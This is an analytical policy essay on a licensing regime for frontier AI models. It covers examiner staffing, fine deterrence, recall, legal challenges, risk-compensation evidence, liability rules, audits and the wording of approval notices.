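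The comparison with banking is misleading because the United States has thousands of banks and only a handful of frontier developers. Suppose that six developers each submit eight models a year, and that a team of ten examiners spends 30 days on each model. One team could review about ten models a year, so the authority would need five teams, or 50 people, for the 48 applications. Twelve resident inspectors at each company would add 72. Doubling the total to allow for lawyers, security staff and people to reproduce reported jailbreaks would bring the staff to about 250, less than half of one per cent of the number of bank examiners.

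Licence fees could pay for the agency's staff and tests. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a new drug application with clinical data. At $5 million per model, 48 applications would raise $240 million, or nearly $1 million for each employee, and much of that could pay for the computing used in tests. An agency that depends on fees may become too lenient with the companies that pay them, a long-standing complaint about the FDA.

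The main obstacle is probably finding people who understand frontier models, rather than money or headcount. The authority would have to recruit them from the companies it regulates, which can pay them far more, and some would expect to go back. If it couldn't find them, it would be tempted to let the developers' own staff do the examining, as the FAA did with Boeing.

### When a fine would deter

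A developer that cares only about money will obey the law if

q × F > G

where q is the chance that the authority catches it, F is the penalty and G is what it gains by evasion. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill of 2025 sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of a violation. That sounds severe, but OpenAI's reported revenue of about $50 billion a year comes to $137 million a day.

If a company of that size released a model without permission, and the model added 10% to its revenue for 90 days, it would gain about $1.23 billion. The minimum fine for the same period is $90 million, so the company would keep 93% of the extra revenue even if it were certain to be caught. The table shows how large the daily fine would have to be.

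| Chance of being caught | Daily fine needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|
| 100% | $14 million |
| 50% | $27 million |
| 25% | $55 million |
| 10% | $137 million |

Revenue exaggerates the gain, because the company must pay for the computing that serves its customers. If only half of the extra revenue were profit, the figures in the table would halve. But a company might also gain customers who stay for years. The fine in the bill is a minimum, so a court could impose more, but a legislator who wanted to deter OpenAI shouldn't rely on that.

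Fixed fines also lose their force quickly when a company's revenue is growing fast. In October 2025 Anthropic was projecting annualised revenue of $20 billion to $26 billion for 2026, according to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*. A fine of $1 million a day would have been less than 2% of that. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. After a year of tenfold growth, a fixed fine is a tenth as large relative to revenue.

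Penalties based on revenue avoid this. The European Union can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which for OpenAI would be $1.5 billion. That would be enough to cancel the gain in the example if the chance of being caught were above 82%. Suspending the company's existing licences may be a better deterrent. Thirty days without any revenue would cost OpenAI about $4.1 billion, enough to deter the same violation even if the chance of being caught were only 30%. But a suspension would also hurt customers, so officials might hesitate to impose one, and the company might count on that.

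None of these penalties would deter a small developer with nothing to lose. It could publish a model's weights, fail to pay the fine and go bankrupt. Criminal liability for executives would deter some of these developers, but not those whose executives live abroad.

### Making a refusal hold

A refusal has to last long enough for the developer to repair the fault, and a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act might lapse before a serious one was fixed. A licence avoids that problem if the law treats silence from the authority as a refusal and keeps the model off the market during an appeal.

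Recall is technically easy for a hosted model, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed, but it is difficult in practice because so many people rely on these models. The authority could make recall less disruptive by requiring developers to keep the previous approved version ready to take over. It should also be able to withdraw one function, such as control of a computer, and leave the rest available. With these milder options, officials would be less likely to repeat what the FAA did after the first 737 MAX crash, when it waited for more evidence while a faulty product stayed in use.

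A model that is refused a licence still has to be protected from theft. Security rules have to apply from the start of training, when the weights first exist, and *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator check security before authorising a training run. The regulator could also be a security risk. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let the Department of Energy demand the weights of every advanced system, so a spy who broke into the department's computers might find several companies' best models there. Testing each model on the developer's premises would be safer. *Certified Safe* also recommends security rules for the regulator's information and staff, partly to protect trade secrets.

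Internal use is the largest gap in a licence that covers only release. *Certified Safe* gives it as an example of non-compliance, the first of its five major challenges. METR's findings add to the concern. If Anthropic now makes two years of progress in one, as its benchmark scores imply, a company that used a model internally for six months after being refused a licence could make about as much progress as once took a year. It would lose sales in the meantime, but it might return with a much more powerful model. A refusal should therefore state which internal uses may continue. These would have to include work to repair the model, and inspectors would have to check that the company wasn't labelling other work as repair.

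The licensing authority can best influence foreign developers by controlling access to the American market. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model there, wherever the company is based, and the authority could likewise require foreign developers to accept inspections if they want American customers. That won't affect a foreign laboratory that publishes its model's weights. Governments would need an agreement to cover such laboratories, and so far the United States and China have got only as far as a hotline for reporting incidents. Amodei welcomes the hotline but wants wider coordination on safety, and would keep American export controls on chips while the two countries negotiate.

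### Whether a licence would survive in court

American courts have not ruled on a licence for AI models, because Congress has never required one. The most serious challenge would probably come under the First Amendment, under which judges are very suspicious of any rule that requires official permission to publish.

Export licensing of encryption software is a close precedent. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed an export licence before he could publish the source code of an encryption program, and he sued. A panel of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled in 1999 that the code was protected expression and that the licence was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing.

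A judge could distinguish model weights from Bernstein's program, because programmers read source code to exchange ideas and nobody reads billions of weights. Courts also let legislators regulate what software does. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it. If judges did treat weights as fully protected speech, they might apply the rule from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, which requires the censor to act quickly, go to court and prove its case. A licence differs from a blocking power because the developer bears the burden of proof, and this rule would shift that burden to the regulator.

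A licence for a hosted service looks legally safer than one for publishing weights, since a service can be regulated as a business activity. Unfortunately, publishing weights is also irreversible.

Other challenges would be about procedure:

- Since 2024 courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, and they expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives an agency power over a major question. An authority that stretched an old statute to cover AI models would be likely to lose.
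- The Supreme Court also ruled in 2024 that defendants can insist on a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks fines for fraud. An AI authority might need to prove fraud to a jury too, which would make large fines slower.
- Businesses can usually demand a chance to object before officials search their records. The Supreme Court has recognised only a few exceptions for closely regulated industries, among them gun dealers and mines, so the law should give inspectors' access a clear legal basis.
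- Developers need to know the standard they have to meet. The White House would not say in August whether it planned to publish its framework for voluntary reviews, as Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported. A secret framework is awkward even for volunteers, and a court would be unlikely to let an authority punish someone under one.

The government avoided most of these questions in June by using export controls, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review. The exemption lets the government act quickly, but it leaves a company little chance to test whether the government was right. The powers are also meant for dealing with foreigners rather than for keeping Americans safe.

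### The argument that enforcement can't work

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, a 2023 essay in AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that none of this would be enough. Malicious developers can ignore a licensing law, they wrote, so the government would have to monitor data centres, including ever smaller ones in every country as training gets cheaper. They conceded that a rule for only the most powerful models might be more feasible, but unless every capable developer complied voluntarily, enforcing it would take "extraordinary powers". Even then, it would help for a few years at most before too many people could afford to train such models.

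Events have strongly supported the premise about cost. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that training an image classifier of a given quality became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7 times cheaper each year. Ho and colleagues estimate a much faster gain for recent models, sixfold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in a little over two and a half years. Anthropic's disclosure about its own training makes the trend hard to dismiss.

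Their premise that the know-how is already widespread has held up less well. It was true of models like Falcon, which they estimated could be trained in two months on 384 chips for under $1 million. Chinese developers do publish strong models within months of the frontier, but ChinaTalk thinks they would be about twice as far behind if they couldn't learn from American ones. Anthropic evidently believes it knows things its competitors don't, or it would have had less reason to cut METR's report so heavily.

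Ordinary powers seem to be enough to enforce a licence against a large American company. The government used an existing law to get Fable 5 taken down within hours, without putting anyone's data centre under surveillance. The leading developers have known addresses, large contracts and investors who dislike lawbreaking. Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that enforcement requires extraordinary powers is right for an anonymous group, or for a foreign laboratory that publishes its weights, but it isn't clear that even those powers would work.

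The estimate of a few years may have been too generous. The lag of Chinese models behind American ones suggests that refusing to license a single American model would delay the release of comparable models by only about seven months.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that licensing would leave a few companies in charge of the technology. They worry that thousands of products would then share one model's security flaws, and that those companies would gain too much influence over public opinion. Mowshowitz replies to such objections that a licence can't easily be both unenforceable and stifling, since it won't hold back competition if developers can ignore it.

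This reply works against critics who make both complaints about the same companies, but a law can be strict with some people and useless against others, so both complaints can be true. A university laboratory or a startup with American investors would apply for a licence, wait and pay the fee, while a criminal group would download a foreign model. The reply works best if the worst dangers come from the most advanced models, because the few companies that can build those are the ones a government can reach. It works less well for dangers that older or cheaper models can also pose.

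### A minimum set of powers

A licence that covered large domestic developers, and didn't pretend to cover everyone, would need at least the powers in this table.

| Power | Gap it would fill | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory registration, with reports of large training runs | Models that nobody declares | State disclosure laws in the US; notification to the Commission in the EU |
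| Access to weights, unguarded versions and all test records | Selective or false evidence | Voluntary agreements in the US and UK; the EU can demand access for evaluations |
| Inspectors chosen by the authority | Differences between public and private accounts | METR's team at Anthropic, chosen by the company |
| Protection and rewards for whistleblowers | Tests and training runs hidden from inspectors | Protection for some employees under SB 53, but no rewards |
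| Fines based on revenue, and suspension of other licences | Evasion that pays | Fines of up to 3% of turnover in the EU; up to $1 million per violation under SB 53 |
| Refusal that covers internal use | Dangerous models that are used but never sold | None |
| Recall, in whole or in part | Flaws found after approval | A recall power in the EU; export controls in the US |
| Security rules from the start of training | Theft of a refused model | Binding duties for the largest models in the EU; mostly company policy in the US |

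Congress could create most of these measures without a licence, and the FRONTIER Act already contains versions of several. Registration, access and whistleblower protection should probably come first, because they take time to set up and are the least likely to fail in court. An authority that had the power to refuse models before it had the means to examine them would also have to rely on whatever developers chose to show it.

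## Does the reassurance do harm or good?

Even with all of those powers, a licensing authority would sometimes approve a dangerous model. The public could still be better off than with no licence, unless the approval made people careless. Critics who think it would are relying on three premises:

- People read an approval as a statement that the model is safe.
- Believing this, they take less care.
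- The lost care does more harm than the licence prevents.

The last premise is the hardest to establish. Suppose a licence prevents a share r of the expected harm from AI, and carelessness then raises the remaining harm by a share k. The licence leaves the public worse off only if

(1 − r)(1 + k) > 1

which is the same as k > r / (1 − r).

| Harm the licence prevents | Rise in the remaining harm that would cancel the benefit |
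|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 36% | 56% |
| 80% | 400% |

The 36% figure comes from the invented five-link example and holds only if all dangerous models are equally harmful. The critics' argument is quite plausible for a weak licence that people mistake for a strong one. But if a licence prevented 80% of the harm, carelessness would have to make the remaining harm five times as bad to cancel the benefit.

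### Safety caps, helmets and masks

In 1972 the FDA required protective caps on aspirin and some other medicines, to stop small children from opening the bottles. In 1984 the economist Kip Viscusi reported that the caps had no significant effect on aspirin poisonings, while the rate at which children swallowed painkillers in general had risen alarmingly. He argued that parents left the awkward caps off, or left "child-proof" bottles within reach, and became less careful even with medicines that had no safety caps. He called this the lulling effect. In a wider study, *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, he again found no fall in poisonings from products with caps, and a rise in poisonings from related products without them.

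An AI licence could do harm in the same way. If official approval of the big American models made people less careful with chatbots in general, much of the extra harm might come from models that no examiner had checked.

Safety caps look better in later evidence. Los Angeles Times' *Child-Resistant Packaging a Proven Lifesaver* (1996) reports a study in which the US Consumer Product Safety Commission credited the caps on prescription drugs with a 45% fall in the number of young children killed by those drugs each year, or about 460 lives saved since 1974. The commission regulates such products, so it had an interest in the result. But this finding and Viscusi's can both be true, because Viscusi looked mainly at aspirin and other painkillers, and at poisonings rather than deaths.

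Researchers have since looked for the same effect, usually called risk compensation, in many other settings. In *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?*, Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau (2020) examined systematic reviews of several measures that people often say encourage recklessness. Cyclists and skiers in helmets did not appear to take more risks. In randomised trials, people taking a drug to prevent HIV caught other sexually transmitted infections at about the same rate as people who weren't taking it. People vaccinated against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer, were less likely to have unprotected sex. Mantzari and colleagues noticed that observational studies find risk compensation more often than experiments do, and they want researchers to abandon the theory. They concede that researchers still disagree about risk compensation among drivers.

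For face masks, at least, it seems too early to dismiss risk compensation, the idea that people take more risks when they feel protected. Millest, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence either way. In most laboratory experiments people kept less distance from someone in a mask, but in most field experiments they kept the same distance or more. Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021), in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used phone location data and found that Americans spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home after a mask order, and went to restaurants more. They couldn't tell whether this increased infections overall. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* concludes that the compensation is at best partial.

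People sometimes take less care when they feel protected, but seldom enough to cancel out the protection. That is fairly encouraging for a licence, but cyclists differ from the people an AI model might harm. A cyclist's own care helps protect the cyclist, whereas most victims of an engineered pathogen would never have used the model, and being cautious about chatbots would not have saved them.

AI safety depends largely on how careful institutions are. A company decides whether to let an AI agent into its payroll system, a developer decides whether to run tests that the examiners didn't ask for, and legislators decide whether they have dealt with the problem. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) warns that AI rules can look like a solution without being one. It suggests that tighter regulation of the laboratories that could produce a bioweapon may do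 more good than rules for models. If Congress passed a licensing law, felt that it had taken care of bioweapons, and so never passed the laboratory rules, that would be a serious harm. Helmet studies can't establish how likely that is.

### What people make of labels on AI

The closest evidence on AI comes from experiments with seals and warnings on simpler products. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and decide how much an adviser should invest. One group was given an AI adviser but no information about its quality. A second group's AI adviser was certified by TÜV, a German inspection body best known for checking cars. A third group was told that a mathematical proof guaranteed that the AI worked correctly, and a fourth had a human adviser.

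The three AI groups invested an average of €51,673, €54,454 and €56,020. These differences could easily be due to chance, as could the differences in how much people said they trusted the AI. People who heard about the proof did feel they understood the adviser better. The money was imaginary, and a study of this size could miss a small effect.

The certificate also came with a plain statement that it did not ensure the adviser worked correctly. Perhaps the statement stopped people from reading too much into the certificate, or perhaps they ignored both. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because nobody saw the certificate without the statement.

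A government seal might have more influence. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) also found that seals generally made no difference to people's trust in an AI system, except among those who trusted the organisation behind the seal. People can also misunderstand what a seal covers. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which shoppers took an online shop's seal as a promise about the quality of the goods, when it covered only the site's business and security practices.

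The choice of words matters too. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI before asking about AI in cars. Reading the "trustworthy" guidelines made people see the technology as more benevolent, but didn't significantly change their judgements of particular situations.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that an authority could prevent overconfidence just by adding a warning. The researchers had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that had been instructed to take the user's side. Some saw a banner throughout saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot and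 their opinion of its objectivity, but it had no reliable effect on how right they felt they had been or on whether they meant to make amends. The researchers conclude that such warnings may offer "a false sense of protection".

The evidence that an approval would make AI users careless is weak. But if an approval did have that effect, a line of small print probably wouldn't undo it.

### When approval blocks a lawsuit

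Approval can also make the developer less careful if it stops injured people from suing. American law has barred such suits in some cases and allowed them in others, even for products that the same agency approves.

In 1996 a balloon catheter burst while a doctor was using it to widen Charles Riegel's artery. The FDA had given the catheter full approval. Riegel and his wife sued the manufacturer, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court ruled against them. A federal statute forbids states to set safety requirements for devices that differ from or add to the federal ones. The Court decided that a state jury would be doing that if it found an approved design unsafe. Patients can still sue a company that broke the FDA's requirements. The ruling generally doesn't protect makers of devices that took the shorter 510(k) route, which nearly all medical AI has taken.

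Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of her arm after an injection of the anti-nausea drug Phenergan went wrong. The FDA had approved both the drug and its label, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the US Supreme Court let her keep the damages a Vermont jury had awarded for an inadequate warning. It did so because Congress had not barred such claims for drugs and the company could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA. Approval of a drug is generally a minimum that the manufacturer may have to exceed, though there are exceptions, notably for most generic drugs.

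Congress could write either rule into an AI licensing law. Under the device rule, a developer would have good reason to satisfy the examiners and then stop looking for dangers. If its staff found a new one after approval, the developer would have less to lose by keeping quiet. Victims would also bear more of the losses from the authority's mistakes. Under the drug rule, the developer would still have to worry about what the examiners had missed.

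Amodei wants something close to the drug rule. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and strongly agrees with, he writes that AI companies should be responsible for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that complying with AI legislation should not protect them. He also rejects the view that liability alone would be enough. Other proposals would instead protect developers from claims over users' misuse if they accepted oversight by an approved private body. That would give companies a reason to volunteer, but it would make a weak examination more dangerous. A reasonable compromise would let a developer show a jury its approval as evidence of care, but not as a complete defence.

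### Confidence that people have reason for

Advocates of licensing can point to benefits that don't depend on examiners catching anything. In 2007, Carpenter and Michael Ting published a mathematical model of approval in which a firm knows more about its product than the regulator but has to run its tests in the open. Carpenter and Ezell draw on it to argue that the prospect of refusal makes firms test more.

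Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous and would release it on those odds without further tests. Now suppose an authority refuses any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. If a test catches 80% of dangerous models and passes 95% of safe ones, a clean result would lower the 10% to about 2.3%. The developer would need a second clean result, from a test that makes different mistakes, to lower it to about 0.5%. It would run two more tests instead of none, and might find a fault that it could fix. Most of this benefit would disappear if the developer could hide a bad result and try again.

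The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, convened experts on the FDA and AI policy and concluded from their discussion that approval is as useful for producing information as for keeping out bad products. Before the FDA existed, much of the drug industry was opaque. Companies now have to give the FDA large amounts of internal documentation, which it reworks for the public, and a field of expertise has grown up around this information. Doctors and insurers can use it to reject a drug the FDA has approved. Hardly anyone plays a similar role for AI. AI Now also thinks that regulators have the most influence just before a product enters the market, because that is when companies most want something from them.

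The reassurance can be valuable. In 2010 Carpenter, Justin Grimmer and Eric Lomazoff argued that approval can give consumers enough confidence to use products they would otherwise avoid. For example, a market might have 100 AI products that buyers can't tell apart. Sixty are good and worth $100 to each buyer, and 40 are bad and cost each buyer $200. Someone who picks at random loses $20 on average, so sensible people buy nothing and the good products go unused. If an authority approves 57 of the good products and only eight of the bad ones, a buyer who picks at random from the approved list gains about $63 on average.

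Now suppose the authority approves all 100 and people believe it has checked them. They buy with the same confidence and lose $20 each. A survey of public trust would give the same result in both countries.

People's confidence in a product is warranted if they would have been less confident had the product been worse. In a dissertation on trust in AI, Scharowski says the aim is for people to trust or distrust a system as much as its actual trustworthiness justifies. How much confidence a licence justifies depends on how much more often the authority approves safe models than dangerous ones. An authority that approves 95% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones gives people a good reason to be more confident. If it approves nearly every model, its approval gives them almost no reason to be more confident, however thorough the paperwork.

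Too little trust also does harm. A hospital that refuses to use a good diagnostic model because it can't tell good models from bad ones may miss cancers that the model would have found.

### Delay, incumbents and politics

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release. The White House soon softened its position. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, Castro calls the idea the wrong response to a real problem. He points out that safety reviews for new aircraft take five to nine years, while developers replace their models within months.

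Drug reviews have become quicker, but they would still be too slow for AI models. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) gives a median review time of 2.8 years for 1986 to 1992 and about ten months for standard applications in 2018. Some of that improvement may have come from accepting weaker evidence. Chinese developers trail American ones by six or seven months, so a ten-month review of an American model would last longer than that lead. A 30-day review is much easier to defend, though it would still take up a sixth of the time that a model leads the market if that lead lasts six months. The delay would also hold up useful work, such as finding software flaws before criminals do.

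A licence would probably favour large companies over small ones. A fee of $5 million per model is well under a day's revenue for OpenAI but could be a quarter of everything a startup has raised. Guha and colleagues draw a comparison with the drug industry, where bringing a new product to market costs a median of $1.1 billion and few firms can compete. They also note that several companies that want AI licensing might benefit from it, and that the number of organisations lobbying on AI rose from 30 in 2017 to 158 in 2022. Concentrating the industry in fewer companies could also harm safety if it left fewer outsiders able to study the models and find their faults.

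Legislators could limit this by scaling the fee to revenue and exempting models that show no dangerous abilities in a quick test. They would find it harder to limit capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. AI Now observes that the FDA has to account for its budget to the companies whose fees support it.

Recent events give the most support to the objection that officials could misuse licensing for political ends. The Cato Institute expects officials to use the approval process to punish companies they dislike, and thinks the temptation would be greater for a product that can write about politics. Castro asks how Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War would have gone if the government could have delayed all of the company's new models.

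But the government already has much of this power. It shut down Fable 5 without a licensing law, and Cato reports that OpenAI delayed a model after the White House asked it to. A statute with a clear standard and a right of appeal might restrain officials more than the present arrangement does. It would also create a new risk, because a hostile administration could block a model by never ruling on its licence. Developers would need the right to ask a court to order a decision by a fixed date.

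### Would audits or lawsuits stop more?

Guha and colleagues prefer incident reporting and outside audits under government supervision. Others would rely mainly on liability. The table compares how a licence and each of these alternatives would deal with different dangerous releases if the government had no separate power to block a model.

| Dangerous release | Licence | Disclosure with audits | Liability |
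|---|---|---|---|
| The developer knows of the danger but expects a profit | Stops it if the examiners find the danger or the evidence is too thin | Stops it only if publicity changes the developer's mind | Stops it if the developer expects to pay more than it gains |
| The developer hasn't looked hard enough | Forces it to test | Auditors may find the fault, and many developers would fix it | Gives it a reason to look |
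| Nobody could have found the danger | Misses it | Misses it, though incident reports may limit the damage | Misses it, and may not compensate the victims |
| The developer is small and has few assets | Stops it only if the rule covers the model | Has the same gap in coverage | Hardly deters it |
| A foreign laboratory publishes the weights | Misses it | Misses it | Rarely reaches the laboratory |

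The great advantage of liability is that nobody has to decide in advance which risks are acceptable. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) considers that decision difficult for an approval agency while experts disagree about the dangers. Liability works best for fairly common harms that a company can afford to pay for. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm to the public is $10 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $100 million. It would gain by releasing the model for any profit above that. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but few insurers could pay for a pandemic. AI Now adds that victims would struggle to prove that an AI system had caused their injury.

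Independent auditors can find much of what an official examination would find. Guha and colleagues fear that auditors whom developers pay as "hired guns" would become rubber stamps. They cite an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory had chosen and paid its own environmental auditor, and the auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. Esther Duflo and other economists assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others check their readings. The auditors became more honest, and the factories then cut their pollution. An AI authority could copy this fairly cheaply, whether or not it also licensed models.

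A licence adds most when a developer wants to go ahead and the evidence is too thin for the government to prove a danger, as it was with thalidomide. It matters even more when nobody can undo the release, as with published weights, because a blocking power is useless if officials use it a week late. For a hosted model, good audits and a quick blocking power might achieve nearly as much with less delay.

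### Keeping an approval from claiming too much

Other regulators already try to stop companies from exaggerating what an official decision means. An American prospectus must state that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not approved the shares, and that it is a crime to claim otherwise. Under FDA rules, it is misleading for the maker of a 510(k) device to give the impression that the agency has officially approved the device. An AI law could similarly forbid developers from advertising a licensed model as "government-certified safe".

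The authority would have to follow the same rule itself. It could replace the original notice for Larkspur 3 with something like this:

> The Office permits the developer to offer Larkspur 3 to the public until 30 June 2027. The permission covers only the hosted model with the filters that the Office examined. Examiners tested whether the model could help with biological weapons or hacking, but not how it behaves when it directs other AI agents. The Office has not found that Larkspur 3 is safe for every use, and this permission does not protect the developer from claims for injury.

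The expiry date means the developer has to return with evidence from real use, just as Volkswagen had to return for each year's cars. A year seems about right for a hosted model, because attackers' methods improve quickly. An expiry date would be misleading for published weights, because the copies would keep working after it.

The authority should publish its reasons for both approvals and refusals, including any disagreement among its examiners, and share sensitive details privately with judges and congressional committees. Published reasons would make political misuse easier to spot, since a company could show that the authority had approved a rival's model on weaker evidence.

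The authority could go further and publish forecasts. Suppose it defines "serious incident" in advance and gives each of 50 approved models a 2% chance of having one within a year. It should then expect about one incident. If the forecasts were right and the incidents independent, there would be only about a 2% chance of four or more, so that many would give the public good reason to think the authority was overconfident. These forecasts couldn't test its judgement of catastrophes, but an authority that is badly wrong about ordinary incidents probably shouldn't be trusted on rarer ones.

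Before using any of this wording, the authority should test it on ordinary readers and on businesses that buy AI. It should ask what they think the notice rules out and watch what they do, because Ibrahim and colleagues found that a warning can change people's opinions without changing their behaviour. Where care really matters, the law shouldn't depend on anyone reading the notice. If a model can safely suggest drug doses only if a nurse checks them, the licence should require the developer to block each dose until a nurse confirms it.
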